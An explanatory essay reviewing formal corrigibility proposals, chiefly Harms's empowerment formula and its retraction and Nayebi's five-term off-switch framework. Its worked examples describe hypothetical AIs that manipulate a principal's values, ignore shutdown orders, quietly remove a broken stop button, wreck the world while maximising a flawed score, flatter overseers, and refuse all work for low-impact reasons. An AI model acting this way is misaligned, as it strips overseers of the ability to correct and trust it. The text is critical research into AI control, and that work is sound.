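D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51,

and the factor is 0.6. An AI that trained the servants but also changed her tastes this much would score 19.2 × 0.6 = 11.5 instead of 19.2.

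*Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a review of the whole series, summarizes the formula as empowerment times low impact. This is a little generous, because the second factor counts only the AI's impact on the principal's values. An AI could demolish half the town to build a better kitchen without lowering its score, unless doing so changed what Alice wanted or reduced her power. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the goal as empowering people "to guide, correct, and control" the AI. The formula is broader because it can measure power over any domain, so the designer has to choose one that includes the AI.

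### What multiplying does

Harms first sketched a points system for the stop button problem. The AI got 50 points if the principal could give commands that reflected her preferences, got another 100 for following them, and lost 200 for manipulating her. Once he had a measure of manipulation, he saw that this wouldn't work because almost anything an AI does has a tiny chance of changing someone's values, so almost every policy would lose the 200 points.

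His measure of manipulation was

manipulation(π) = (1 + any loss of power) / similarity − 1.

This measure is 0 if the AI neither disempowers the principal nor changes her values. It is 10 if she loses 10 points of power and her values stay the same, and 21 if she loses 10 points and the similarity is 0.5. Harms multiplied the two parts because he saw no obvious way to decide how much change in someone's values 15 points of empowerment is worth. The final score also multiplies its two parts.

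But because the formula multiplies power by similarity, a large enough gain in power can make up for a change in values. With a similarity of 0.6, an AI scores higher by changing the principal's values if doing so lets it raise her power by more than two-thirds. If changing Alice's values let it raise her power by 40 points, it would score 24, compared with 19.2 for the AI that only trains the servants. The formula therefore discourages manipulation without ruling it out, and an AI that is good at empowering people can manipulate them a lot and still score higher.

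Multiplying by similarity also gives the wrong ranking when empowerment is negative. An AI that lowers Alice's power by 10 points and leaves her values alone scores −10. If it also changes her values until the similarity is 0.6, it gets a better score of −6. A maximiser would avoid both policies, because doing nothing scores 0. But someone using the formula to compare two harmful AIs would rank the one that also changes Alice's values higher.

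### The stop button again

We can apply the formula to Soares and colleagues' problem with "running" and "stopped" as the only outcomes. The operator values the outcome she wants at 10 points and the other at 0. Under Q, she is equally likely to want either one. Under the null policy, the crane stands idle whatever she does, so her power is 0.

| What the crane AI does | Power | Similarity | Score |
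|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for her signal and obeys it | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Jams the button and runs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stops at once because it is sure she wants that | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frightens her into pressing, whatever she wants | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes what she wants, then obeys | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |

If the crane obeys, the operator gets 10 points by acting on her own wish and an average of 5 by acting on a random one, so her power is the difference, 5 points. In the second, third and fourth rows, the outcome is the same whatever she wants, so the two terms cancel. The last row uses the same shift in values as before, from 90 and 10 per cent to 50 and 50.

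The AI doesn't stop on its first move even if it is almost certain that she wants it off, because it then couldn't respond to a different order. According to Harms, it would use that move to protect her values, help her express them and prepare to carry out whatever she might ask. It would also gain by mending the button's cable if fraying let only nine presses in ten through, because that fault lowers her power from 5 to 4.5. If the domain covers every crane on the quay, building a second crane that ignores the button lowers her power too. The indifference designs gave the AI no reason to mend the cable, and tailcalled's formula rewarded it for building the second crane.

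The score also rises when the principal has better ways to express their preferences. If a queen always orders her favourite dish and her servants carry out every order correctly, a choice of two dishes gives her about 33 points of power, a choice of three about 50, and a choice of nine about 80. An AI maximising the formula would therefore have an incentive to give the operator more than a single button.

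This solves only part of the 2015 problem, because the AI does only preparation, not work on a task, before the operator acts. To cover the rest, the principal must be able to order the AI to start work and later order it to stop.

### Forcing an easy order

A reader objected that some orders are easier to carry out than others. If pizza is the easiest dish to provide, the AI might push Alice to order pizza every time, without changing her values, and then serve it perfectly.

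Harms replied that this would leave the principal with no power. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, acting on v and acting on v′ produce the same order and the same dinner, so the difference is 0. The reader accepted this for a single round. Harms also suspects that one could prove more generally that any pressure on the principal's action that comes from the AI and not from her values disempowers her.

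The reply works for orders that no longer depend on her values, but the general result cannot hold exactly as stated. Suppose the kitchen can't make cake, and an order for cake brings pizza or broccoli at random. A queen who always orders her favourite then has about 25 points of power. If the AI stops her from ordering cake, she picks the better of the two remaining dishes, and her power rises to about 33.

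This may be harmless, like taking a dead switch off a control panel, but it is less so if the switch is the stop button. An AI would score higher by repairing the button if it can, and otherwise by making sure nobody relies on it. The formula doesn't distinguish between telling the operator that the button is broken and quietly removing it.

### What the similarity factor forbids

Harms thought the similarity factor was the most obvious fault in his formula. It lowers the score for any change the AI causes in the principal's values, including changes she would welcome. His example is an AI that talks to someone about the history of philosophy. If such conversations changed Alice's values as much as in the pizza and cake example, they would lower the score by 40 per cent. The AI might even brainwash her into unlearning what she had learned from it, since this would return her values to what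 they would have been if it had done nothing.

A reader commented on the formula that the factor also prevents the AI from protecting its principal against manipulation by others, probably even if she asks for protection. Suppose a propagandist would change Alice's values from 90 and 10 per cent to 50 and 50 if the AI did nothing. The similarity factor is about 0.69 if the AI blocks the propagandist, which keeps her values at 90 and 10, and 1 if it does not.

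Harms agreed and said the problem was worse. The AI couldn't even let Alice use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep the propagandist out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on behalf of the people who would have influenced her if the AI weren't there.

The same reader had doubted earlier proposals that promised corrigibility without an understanding of human values, and thought the problem with this factor confirmed that doubt. An AI that doesn't understand people's values can hardly tell whether it, or another AI, is manipulating them. Harms conceded that under his formula the AI must develop at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disturbing them. He still thought corrigibility had an advantage, because nobody has to supply a model of those values in advance. That is a real difference, but the design's safety then depends on how well the AI learns something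 that its designers can't define.

Another reader suggested that each instruction could permit a normal amount of influence on the principal's values. Some ways of teaching someone philosophy, for example, would change her values more than others. Under this proposal, the AI should choose a typical way, neither steering her with carefully chosen explanations nor making sure that she never changes her mind, and should ask if it is unsure how much influence she wants. Harms found this promising but worried about the details. A propagandist might offer resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal. If a request to teach philosophy permitted some influence, the AI could use that allowance to change her values as the propagandist wants, in exchange for the resources, instead of using it to teach her.

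Harms lists other gaps. The formula doesn't make the AI behave safely when its model of the world is wrong. It has no separate term for warning the principal about a result she hasn't foreseen. And once the AI believes she is dead, all policies score the same, because a dead principal takes no actions and her power is therefore 0 whatever the AI does.

### Adding up the moments

People give more than one order, and their values change. Harms therefore gave the principal a separate set of values and a separate action at each time step, calculated the score for each step and took the average:

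average corrigibility = (1/T) × the sum over all times t of empowerment at t × similarity at t,

where T is the number of steps. All times count equally, which causes several problems.

Old commands never expire. Suppose the principal orders paperclips at the first step, and the best way to empower the person she was then is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. The AI will always have some reason to do this, however often she later says she has changed her mind. Harms wasn't sure this was entirely bad, because it would also protect an order to make the world good if the principal later developed a brain tumour and tried to revoke it.

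Shutdown also lowers the average, because it leaves the principal's later selves without an obedient AI. Suppose that every hour for ten hours, an operator can order an AI-controlled crane to work at the north berth, work at the south berth or shut down permanently. Sampled values rate these options as they rated the three dishes, and she always orders the one she likes best. In the first hour, she wants a shutdown. If the crane obeys shutdown orders, she has about 50 points of power in that hour and none afterwards, an average of 5. If it picks a berth at random instead, she has about 25 points every hour. A crane that maximises the average therefore ignores the shutdown order. Turner's measure of control over the AI's policy failed in the same way when summed over the hours of a shift.

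For the same reason, the AI may refuse to use up resources in case one of the principal's later selves wants them. Evidence about what she will actually want can't change the calculation, because the formula always draws her later selves' values from Q.

The similarity factor also becomes more dangerous over long periods. If the AI did nothing, people would probably switch it off and build a replacement, which might gradually change their values. The first AI then has a reason to change their values in the same way, to match what they would have become without it. If designers expect AIs to behave like this, they should also expect more brainwashing from the replacement, which gives the first AI a reason to do still more. Harms concluded that any one of these problems would be enough to reject a policy chosen for its high average.

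### Caring about the present

Harms's partial remedy is to give most of the weight to the present. This is difficult because a policy covers every situation the AI may meet and doesn't mark any moment as "now". His solution relies on the fact that a real machine has to work out the time from clocks, memories and other observations. If it can't tell Monday from Tuesday, it must follow the same rule on both days. He therefore weights each time step by how likely the AI thinks that step is to be the present. The more certain the AI is of the time, the closer it comes to caring only about the principal's present values and actions.

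An old order for paperclips then stops counting once the principal has changed her mind, and her later selves no longer count against a shutdown. Harms also suggests comparing the AI's policy with one in which it is inactive only at the present moment. He imagines an AI that tosses a quantum coin every minute and has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute. The baseline is what the principal would value if the AI had just frozen. A minute of inactivity hardly changes anyone's values, so the AI can build her a fortress when she asks for one, even though over the years her values will differ from what they would have been without it.

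The short baseline, however, hardly registers slow changes. Suppose the AI lowers the chance that Alice loves pizza by a tenth of a percentage point every minute. After 400 minutes, the chance has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent. If this change happened all at once, it would reduce the similarity factor to 0.6, but in each minute the factor stays above 0.99999, so a tiny gain in empowerment would make each step worthwhile. Harms proposes an additional penalty, spread over a longer period, for manipulating the principal's past and future selves. This could detect the slow change, but it might also bring back some of the problems with long baselines.

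A reader also worried that an AI that on 6 November cares only about that day's principal might modify itself to keep serving her wishes of 6 November for ever. Harms thought that a truly corrigible AI would instead tell her about the problem and let her decide. His formula's recommendation depends on who would give which order. If almost everyone in Q who would say "make paperclips" values nothing else, the AI should treat the order as a wish for paperclips above all else, including the principal's later control. Harms agreed that this would be a problem. If many people with ordinary values would also give the order, it doesn't imply such a wish.

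The reader also asked whether the formula could handle an operator who assigns a task and then tells the AI to stop partway through. The AI mustn't prevent the stop order to make sure it finishes the task. Harms began a long mathematical answer. His 2024 text had already called this part of the work a trailhead, not a full solution.

### Training on examples instead

Harms wrote that it would be a grave mistake to make a measure like this formula central to training a highly capable AI. The formula is wrong and incomplete, and it would also take far too much computation, because it averages over all possible values, actions and outcomes. Developers would have to train on an approximation.

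He argues that if people have to approximate anyway, they should have the AI imitate a carefully chosen set of examples of corrigible behaviour. People are better at noticing that something is subtly wrong in a concrete situation than at finding an equation that still gives good results when approximated. An AI trained on good examples might pick up the general idea even if nobody has put it into words. This is a reasonable argument about training, but it doesn't settle how to judge the result, since people would also have to recognise corrigible behaviour in situations unlike any of the examples.

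The reader who had criticised the similarity factor asked how anyone would collect the examples. If people disagree about what manipulation is, the examples may reflect incompatible ideas, and the AI would generalise from them sensibly only by luck. Harms accepted that the first set would be a mixture. He would start with a narrow range of familiar tasks, choose conservative and uncontroversial examples, and try to identify every form manipulation could take within that range. Outside it, he would train the AI strongly to be passive. He expects early versions to generalise wrongly in many ways, but mostly by doing too little, and developers could then allow more kinds of activity one at a time.

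In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said there were essentially no training runs, benchmarks or papers testing the idea, and asked for collaborators.

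## How the sampled-values formula rewards ruin

On 19 November 2025, Harms reported that an AI maximising his formula would obey its principal only when her orders contradicted her wishes, and would otherwise make the world as bad as it could. He found the error while working through a toy problem at a reader's request, apparently the question of how to stop an AI partway through a task. The reader who asked that question had just written that the formula looked fine for a single round, but the error occurs there too. No researcher who had read the formula seemed to have noticed it. Harms added that few people had checked his mathematics and that, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had examined it seriously.

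### Where the two terms cancel

The formula measures how much better things go, judged by sampled values v, if the principal acts on v than if she acts on other sampled values v′. In both cases the rest of the world responds as if her values were v′. To expose the problem, Harms makes the simplifying assumptions that the principal's action reveals exactly which values it came from and that the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it chooses.

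The AI's policy then becomes a function f with two inputs. The first is the values she really has, which the AI might read in her face, and the second is the values her order expresses. Her power is

power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))].

The inputs always match in the second term, because both are v′, but they match in the first term only if v and v′ are the same. If v and v′ are the same, both terms equal v(f(v, v)) and the difference is 0, so the AI loses nothing by ruining the world whenever face and order agree. If v and v′ differ, the AI scores best by obeying in the first term, where face and order disagree, and by producing an outcome with very low value under v in the second, where they agree.

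A real principal usually asks for what she wants, so her face and her order agree, and she gets the ruined world.

### A crane that obeys only mistakes

Harms's argument is purely algebraic, so the numbers in this example are not his. Suppose a crane operator can signal "run" or "stop". Half of the sampled value functions score a running crane 1 and a stopped crane 0, and the other half do the reverse. All of them score a wrecked port −1. An obedient crane AI follows the signal. A ruinous one also watches the operator's face, and it follows the signal if her face contradicts it but wrecks the port if the two agree.

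| v favours | v′ favours | Obedient crane | Ruinous crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Running | Stopped | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Stopped | Running | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Stopped | Stopped | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 − (−1) = 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

No policy scores higher than the ruinous one here, because a matching pair always contributes 0 and a differing pair at most 2. The similarity factor protects the principal's values, but it doesn't prevent the ruin, because in a single round she already has her values when she gives the signal, and the crane wrecks the port afterwards.

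The result doesn't depend on the two simplifications. If the operator gives the wrong signal one time in ten, both scores shrink by a fifth, to 0.4 and 0.8. The crane would then obey her only the one time in ten that she signals the opposite of what she wants. A weak AI has the same incentive as a powerful one. If the worst the crane can do is minor damage that everyone rates at −0.1, doing that damage still scores 0.55, which is more than obedience scores.

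More varied values strengthen the incentive. With a thousand equally likely value functions, each highest for a different outcome, the obedient crane scores 0.999 and the ruinous one scores 1.998. Two random draws match only one time in a thousand, so wrecking the port when they match lowers the first term only from 1 to 0.998. It lowers the second term, which is subtracted, from 0.001 to −1.

### What the original reasoning missed

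Harms had reasoned that the AI would do best in the first term by carrying out the order. In the second term it would see only v′, so it couldn't do much damage by the standards of v in particular. If it tried to lower the second term by ignoring orders, it would risk lowering the first as well.

However, the AI doesn't need to know someone's values to harm her, because some outcomes are terrible by almost any values. It also doesn't have to risk much in the first term, because it can infer from a match between face and order that it is almost certainly in the second. In the 2024 text, Harms described the AI's response as a lookup table with both the principal's values and her action as inputs, then concluded that only the action would matter. The ruinous policy uses her values as well. His worked examples didn't reveal this because they compared servants who follow Alice's order with servants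 who go by her face, but included none who checked whether the two agreed.

Harms noted in the 2024 text that the subtracted term could let an AI raise the score by making a world that suits one set of values but is as bad as possible by all the others. He found this "somewhat worrying" and wrote that it probably needed more thought.

That worry applies even to an AI that cannot see the principal's face. Suppose the crane can carry out each order in two ways. The normal way is worth 1 to an operator who wanted the ordered outcome and 0 to one who wanted the other outcome. The spiteful way is worth 0.9 to the first and −1 to the second. If the crane always uses the normal way, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it always uses the spiteful way, the first term is 0.9 and the second, the average of 0.9 and −1, is −0.05, so it scores 0.9 − (−0.05) = 0.95.

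Hiding her wishes from the AI is therefore not enough, and Harms doubts that designers could rely on it anyway. If they choose a policy by assuming that the AI learns about her values only from her actions, but a real AI can learn about them in other ways, nobody knows what the policy will do. He thinks designers would have to teach the AI to ignore what it knows about her values.

### Dropping the subtraction

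The obvious repair, according to Harms, is to keep only the first term:

power = E[v(f(v′, v))].

Under the repaired formula, the obedient crane scores 1 and the ruinous one scores 0. A crane that ignores the operator's signal and guesses from her face scores 0.5, so obeying still scores higher than guessing.

The obedient crane's margin over the ruinous one shrinks quickly as the number of value functions grows. With a thousand of them, the obedient crane scores 1 and the ruinous one 0.998. An exact maximiser would obey, but an AI that only roughly maximises the score has little reason to. A real operator's situation, where her signal matches her wish, makes up a thousandth of the average. tailcalled had found the same weakness in counterfactual scores for long sequences of instructions.

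Harms's own worry is about ambiguous orders. Suppose the operator says "get the port ready", which people with any of the sampled values might say. Nine tenths of those value functions give 1 to a world where the AI takes over all the other cranes, and the rest give it −1. Under the original formula, this order gives her no power whatever the AI does, because she would say the same words whether she acted on v or v′. Under the repaired formula, taking over the cranes scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the AI takes them over if all the value functions give waiting 0. Harms thinks the AI would still have a reason to give her a way to say more precisely what she wants. But if most sampled values favour an AI that gathers power on their behalf, the AI might gather power until she clears up the ambiguity.

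One reader thought the repaired formula was probably fine if Q contained only the fairly short-term goals that a person might plausibly have, which the designers could learn from data. This would remove many of the strange goals in Q. But the designers would have to keep the distribution fixed after learning it, or the AI could gain by making people easier to satisfy.

### Limiting the subtraction

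Another reader suggested subtracting the better of two outcomes, the one where the principal acts on other values and the one where she takes no action. In the two-value example, the crane stands idle without a signal, which is worth 0.5 on average. The obedient crane then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the ruinous one 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. But this works only if the AI can't make the no-action outcome worse. A crane that also wrecks the port whenever the operator gives no signal lowers the subtracted value to −1, and its score goes back up to 1.

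The same reader mentioned a simpler version that subtracts only half of the second term, and said it would prevent the ruin but not stop the AI from accumulating resources and giving them to the user. With two value functions it does prevent the ruin, since the obedient crane scores 0.75 and the ruinous one 0.5. With three the scores are equal, and with four the ruinous crane scores 1.0 and the obedient one 0.875. Subtracting any fixed fraction fails once there are enough value functions, because the loss in the first term keeps shrinking and the gain from the second doesn't. The reader suspected that some repair would work and wished somebody would test one.

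Harms also sketched a repair with a third layer of sampled values, but he thought it made the formula more complicated without clearly capturing what power means.

### Discarding the formula

Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale. He added warnings to the original essays, and *0. CAST* now has a note that the attempt "failed catastrophically". He wrote that the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics. The AI his formula describes would make itself incorrigible, take over the Earth and turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage. It might also torture people and any aliens it found. He took the mistake as very weak evidence that a wrong sign in an AI's objective could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

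In 2024 Harms said that a corrigible agent should keep behaving well even if a cosmic ray flipped the sign of its utility function. He compared such an agent to a factory that makes spacecraft parts, which should respond to damage by slowing down or by stopping and raising the alarm, but never by shipping defective parts. He knew that his formula had no term for this robustness.

He now recommends extreme caution about subtracting any term that represents human values, even hypothetical ones. The rule is useful, but the danger comes from subtracting something the AI can make worse. The score also subtracts the principal's power under the null policy, which is harmless in this respect because the AI's chosen policy can't change that number. Holtman's *virtual self-sabotage*, by contrast, works much like the ruinous crane, because his agent gained by spoiling an imagined future whose value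 the balancing term subtracted.

A reader suggested turning the formula into an exercise. Harms would present the idea and the reasons for hope, warn that it is dangerously broken, and let people look for the flaw before reading the answer. The reader thought that practice at attacking ambitious theories was rare and important.

Readers disagreed about how much the failure matters. One reviewer of the essay series had paid little attention to the formula and didn't see why it would be important for AI systems built with current methods. The reader who had asked about stopping an AI partway thought formulas were still useful for specifying what to train for, and quoted a retrospective on the 2015 work in support. The retrospective argues that someone who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 will struggle to assemble training data for addition in general, or to check that a system has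 learned it. This is a reason to keep looking for a correct formula, but not a reason to train on one that nobody has tried hard to break.

### The dispute over near misses

Harms also withdrew part of his argument for making corrigibility an AI's only goal. *0. CAST* had argued that an almost corrigible AI would not protect its remaining flaws, so it would help its developers remove them and gradually become truly corrigible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had likewise described the target as a broad basin, like a valley in which a ball rolls towards the bottom from wherever it lands. In Harms's example, an AI starts to work out how to subvert its principal, but another part of its reasoning might notice this, leave a note for the developers and shut the AI down, which would help them fix the flaw.

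Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, convinced Harms that the picture of a basin confuses two kinds of closeness. Two AIs can be close in behaviour, because both almost always accept correction, or close in construction, because a small adjustment to one turns it into the other. Suppose that no neural network can be perfectly corrigible but some come very close in behaviour. Developers who had one of these would still have to design a new kind of system to reach perfect corrigibility, and the new system might be much worse. Harms accepts that training might always be able to make progress in small steps, but he calls this a significant extra assumption. The gradual process he had proposed also included larger, deliberate changes.

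His own formula shows that two formulas can be similar in form but lead to very different behaviour. The original and the repaired version differ by one term, but an agent that maximises the original causes ruin, while one that maximises the repaired version obeys.

Gillen's point did not convince the reader who had asked about stopping an AI partway. The reader replied that after a large change, developers would just have to be careful to land in the basin again, and that they might not need large changes if they wanted corrigibility only up to a limited level of ability. Someone else asked how developers could tell whether they were in the basin, and pointed out that an AI moves deeper into it only when people fix its problems. The first reader suggested monitoring the AI's reasoning and training it with overseers who understand corrigibility and don't reward helpful extras nobody asked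 for. The reader wrote that these measures might help an AI get into the basin, but that keeping it there could be harder.

The same reader was more worried about sycophancy. Once an AI is clever enough, telling its overseers what they want to hear probably earns slightly more reward than being corrigible, and the reader guessed that ordinary training would favour sycophancy. Developers might avoid this if they freeze the part of the AI that evaluates outcomes while the AI is still less clever than that.

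Another reader preferred a comparison with evolution. Like cats bred for friendliness, an AI may suit the conditions that shaped it and behave differently when they change. The reader who proposed the floor thought some near misses would be hard to train away. For example, an AI might have a slightly different idea of the principal's power from the one its developers intended, and care only about what a user achieves through her own efforts, measured against what she could have done without its advice.

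*AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion published five days before the retraction, shows that Gillen's disagreement with Harms goes beyond the metaphor. Both men see superintelligent AI as an imminent extinction threat. Harms thinks aiming at corrigibility is the most plausible way to build it without losing control, but Gillen doubts that the attempt would make such an AI behave any better on an early enough try. His point about the two kinds of closeness means that developers can't infer from an AI's good behaviour that its remaining flaws will be easy to fix, though it doesn't show that near misses are beyond repair.

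### When the warning signs disappear

The other doubt is about how developers would find the flaws. Gillen and John Wentworth convinced Harms of it, though he wasn't sure Wentworth would endorse his account. Suppose a mechanic replaces and tightens parts until an engine stops making a grinding noise. She may have fixed the fault or only removed the noise. She can usually find out by running the engine on the road, which is also how engineers learned which noises matter. With a highly capable AI, this kind of test could do permanent damage.

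The alternative is to work from a theory, as someone who understands combustion does when they check an engine's exhaust to see whether the mix of air and fuel is right, or predict the stresses of a long journey without making one. Harms thinks that developers with an equally good theory of minds could correct an AI step by step before releasing it. Without one, he now expects them to run out of visible problems long before the AI is reliably corrigible in unfamiliar situations, and to go on making it look safer without knowing whether it is.

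One reviewer replied that this is a criticism of how people currently train and test AI systems, not of corrigibility as a goal. That is fair, since a developer aiming at any other goal would face the same problem. But the problem is worse for Harms's plan if the signs disappear early, because the plan relied on gradual correction to make up for an imperfect start.

The reader who worried about sycophancy never expected corrigibility to last up to very high levels of ability. This reader hoped to get useful work out of corrigible AIs, which would at least tell their overseers that current approaches are inadequate, while sycophantic AIs would say whatever the overseers liked to hear. The reader would have the corrigible AIs work on biotechnology rather than alignment research, because an AI that studies how AIs come to reject their values might start to reason about itself in the same way.

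### What Harms still defends

Harms still believes corrigibility should be an AI's only goal if people insist on building highly capable AI, though he thinks it would almost certainly be wiser to wait. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in the month before the retraction, Harms thinks any larger preferences about the world, even ones people agree with, would become distorted as an AI improved itself. Harms also argues that other goals alongside corrigibility would give an AI reasons to resist correction, and that those reasons might outweigh its corrigibility.

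He also thinks corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so developers have less to convey correctly. A narrow miss at human values could be catastrophic, whereas a narrow miss at corrigibility might still be recoverable. His doubts about near misses weaken this last argument because they make recovery seem less likely, but they don't reverse the comparison, since he has given no reason to think a near miss at human values would be easier to correct.

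The algebra also doesn't affect Harms's verbal definition. He wrote in 2024 that an agent is corrigible if it robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix flaws in the agent's structure, thoughts and actions, particularly in ways that don't create problems the principal hasn't foreseen. He has since objected to a design, apparently Hudson's, that transforms an existing goal so that the agent accepts correction. As Harms reads it, the transformed agent only works out what the original agent would do and then accepts requests as well. He asked the designer to distinguish this narrow openness to correction from corrigibility as a whole. The designer replied that the transformed agent can reason about its own situation and knows that it is corrigible.

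By September 2026, Harms had posted an explanation of how he evaluates grant applications for corrigibility research and a list of the first grantees of a fund for that research.

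## Ranking several separate terms

Harms's formula lets a large gain in power make up for a change in the principal's values. Aran Nayebi, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, uses five separate terms, weighted so that gains on lower-ranked terms should never make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. In July 2025 he called this the first implementable framework for corrigibility. In November he changed the claim to "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game".

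### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this game in 2017. In it, an AI can act, switch itself off, or ask a human and wait for her answer. The AI and the human want the same thing, but only she knows whether the action is good.

Suppose a crane AI can move a container. The move is worth 10 points with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and only the operator knows which value it has. If the AI acts, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it asks the operator, she allows the move only when it is worth 10 points, so the AI expects 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The AI defers to her because she knows the move's value.

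This reason weakens when the AI also knows something that she doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI has written legacy code or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely. She sees only the version and the AI sees only the code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

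| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, her best reply is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives them an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, they average (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points, so always deferring scores 0.75 points lower.

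Giving her more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best joint plan has the AI run one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the AI describe its code does help, because she can then pick out the two good combinations, and always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best plans whenever the AI can tell her everything it has seen.

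### The five terms

Nayebi adds messages to this game and rewards the AI for asking, whether or not asking leads to the best payoff. The terms, in order of rank, are:

1. *Deference*, U₁, is 1 if the AI asks and waits, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access*, U₂, is −|P(the switch works after the AI's move) − P(the switch works if the AI does nothing this round)|.
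3. *Truthfulness*, U₃, is 1 if every sentence the AI utters is true of the world and of what it has observed, and −1 otherwise. Silence counts as truthful.
4. *Low impact*, U₄, is minus the penalty from attainable utility preservation, which is the average size of the change in a set of test-goal scores compared with doing nothing. Nayebi calculates it from the AI's beliefs because the AI can't see everything. One suggested test goal is that the AI's own terms and weights stay the same.
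5. *Task reward*, U₅, is the ordinary score for the job, which must lie between −B and B.

The AI maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. Each weight must be larger than the next, and three further conditions, the *weight gaps*, must hold:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero impact penalty. If B is 1 and c is ½, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet all the conditions.

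| What the crane AI does | U₁ | U₂ | U₃ | U₄ | U₅ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly, then loads | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Asks honestly, then flattens a fence to load faster | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| Lies to get permission to load more | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Loads without asking | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Asking instead of acting adds 20 points, while the AI could lose at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 on truthfulness, impact and the task combined. Telling the truth adds 12 points, while the AI could lose at most 5 + 2 = 7 on impact and the task. Avoiding even the smallest impact penalty adds 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 the AI could lose on the task.

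### What the theorems say

Theorem 1 covers a single round. If the weights meet the conditions, an AI that maximises the exact total asks whenever it can, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, says only true things and incurs no impact penalty. Within these limits it does the task as well as possible. The proof shows that if a policy sometimes breaks one of these rules, replacing the offending moves raises the total.

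The theorem assumes nothing about how the human replies, as Nayebi stressed in a January 2026 talk. It therefore also covers cases like the file example, where an AI that cared only about the payoff would sometimes not ask.

Theorem 2 allows for errors. It uses three safety margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

The probability that the AI acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

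(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × scoring error).

The planning error is how far the AI's policy falls short of the best possible total, and the scoring error is the largest mistake in the learned total. In the crane example, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 16 per cent.

Theorem 3 extends this to T rounds, where each round counts γ times as much as the one before. Any agent the AI creates inherits its five terms and weights. Each margin must exceed

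ε₀ = (2γ/(1 − γ)) × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅),

which limits how much later rounds can matter. The probability of any failure is then at most

[sum of 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀)] × [planning error + 4 × scoring error/(1 − γ)] × [1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)].

With no errors, it is 0. The theorem also bounds a "control meter", which tracks how much oversight people have lost. It gives a condition under which people do at least as well as if they had shut the AI down at once, provided that Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution hold.

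### What nobody can verify in general

These guarantees no longer hold if an attacker rewrites the AI's terms. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, you could build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility if the program finishes and not otherwise. An algorithm that could check every agent could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe.

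Nayebi gets round this by checking only a limited number of steps. He says a randomised test can do this efficiently and without revealing the AI's weights. In the proof from July 2025, the tester simulates the agent repeatedly, adds noise for privacy and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of violations is below a quarter. This works for an agent that behaves the same way every time. But an agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs would usually pass too, even though the definition of "safe" requires the probability of a violation to be 0.

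### Concessions and criticism

Nayebi writes that his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. The paper's first version proposes a stand-in for each term, such as a benchmark of factual questions for truthfulness. The published version drops the list and leaves methods for learning the terms to future work. In his example of a corrigible AI that does harm, an action is worth −2 and a shutdown is worth −1, but the overseer approves everything, so the AI acts and she gets −2. In the talk, he said that the acceptable probability of failure depends on where people use the AI.

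No critic appears to have published a counterexample to the framework. The objection above to the randomised test and all the tests below are therefore new. They apply Nayebi's definitions to small cases, and no one, including Nayebi, has reviewed them.

### When low impact outranks the task

In the game with many rounds, the AI chooses which action to propose, and it can propose doing nothing. Suppose one of two test goals is "the quay stays full". Loading a ship takes containers off the quay, so U₄ falls to −½. Asking permission to load then scores at most 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5, while asking permission to do nothing scores 16, so the crane asks to do nothing in every round.

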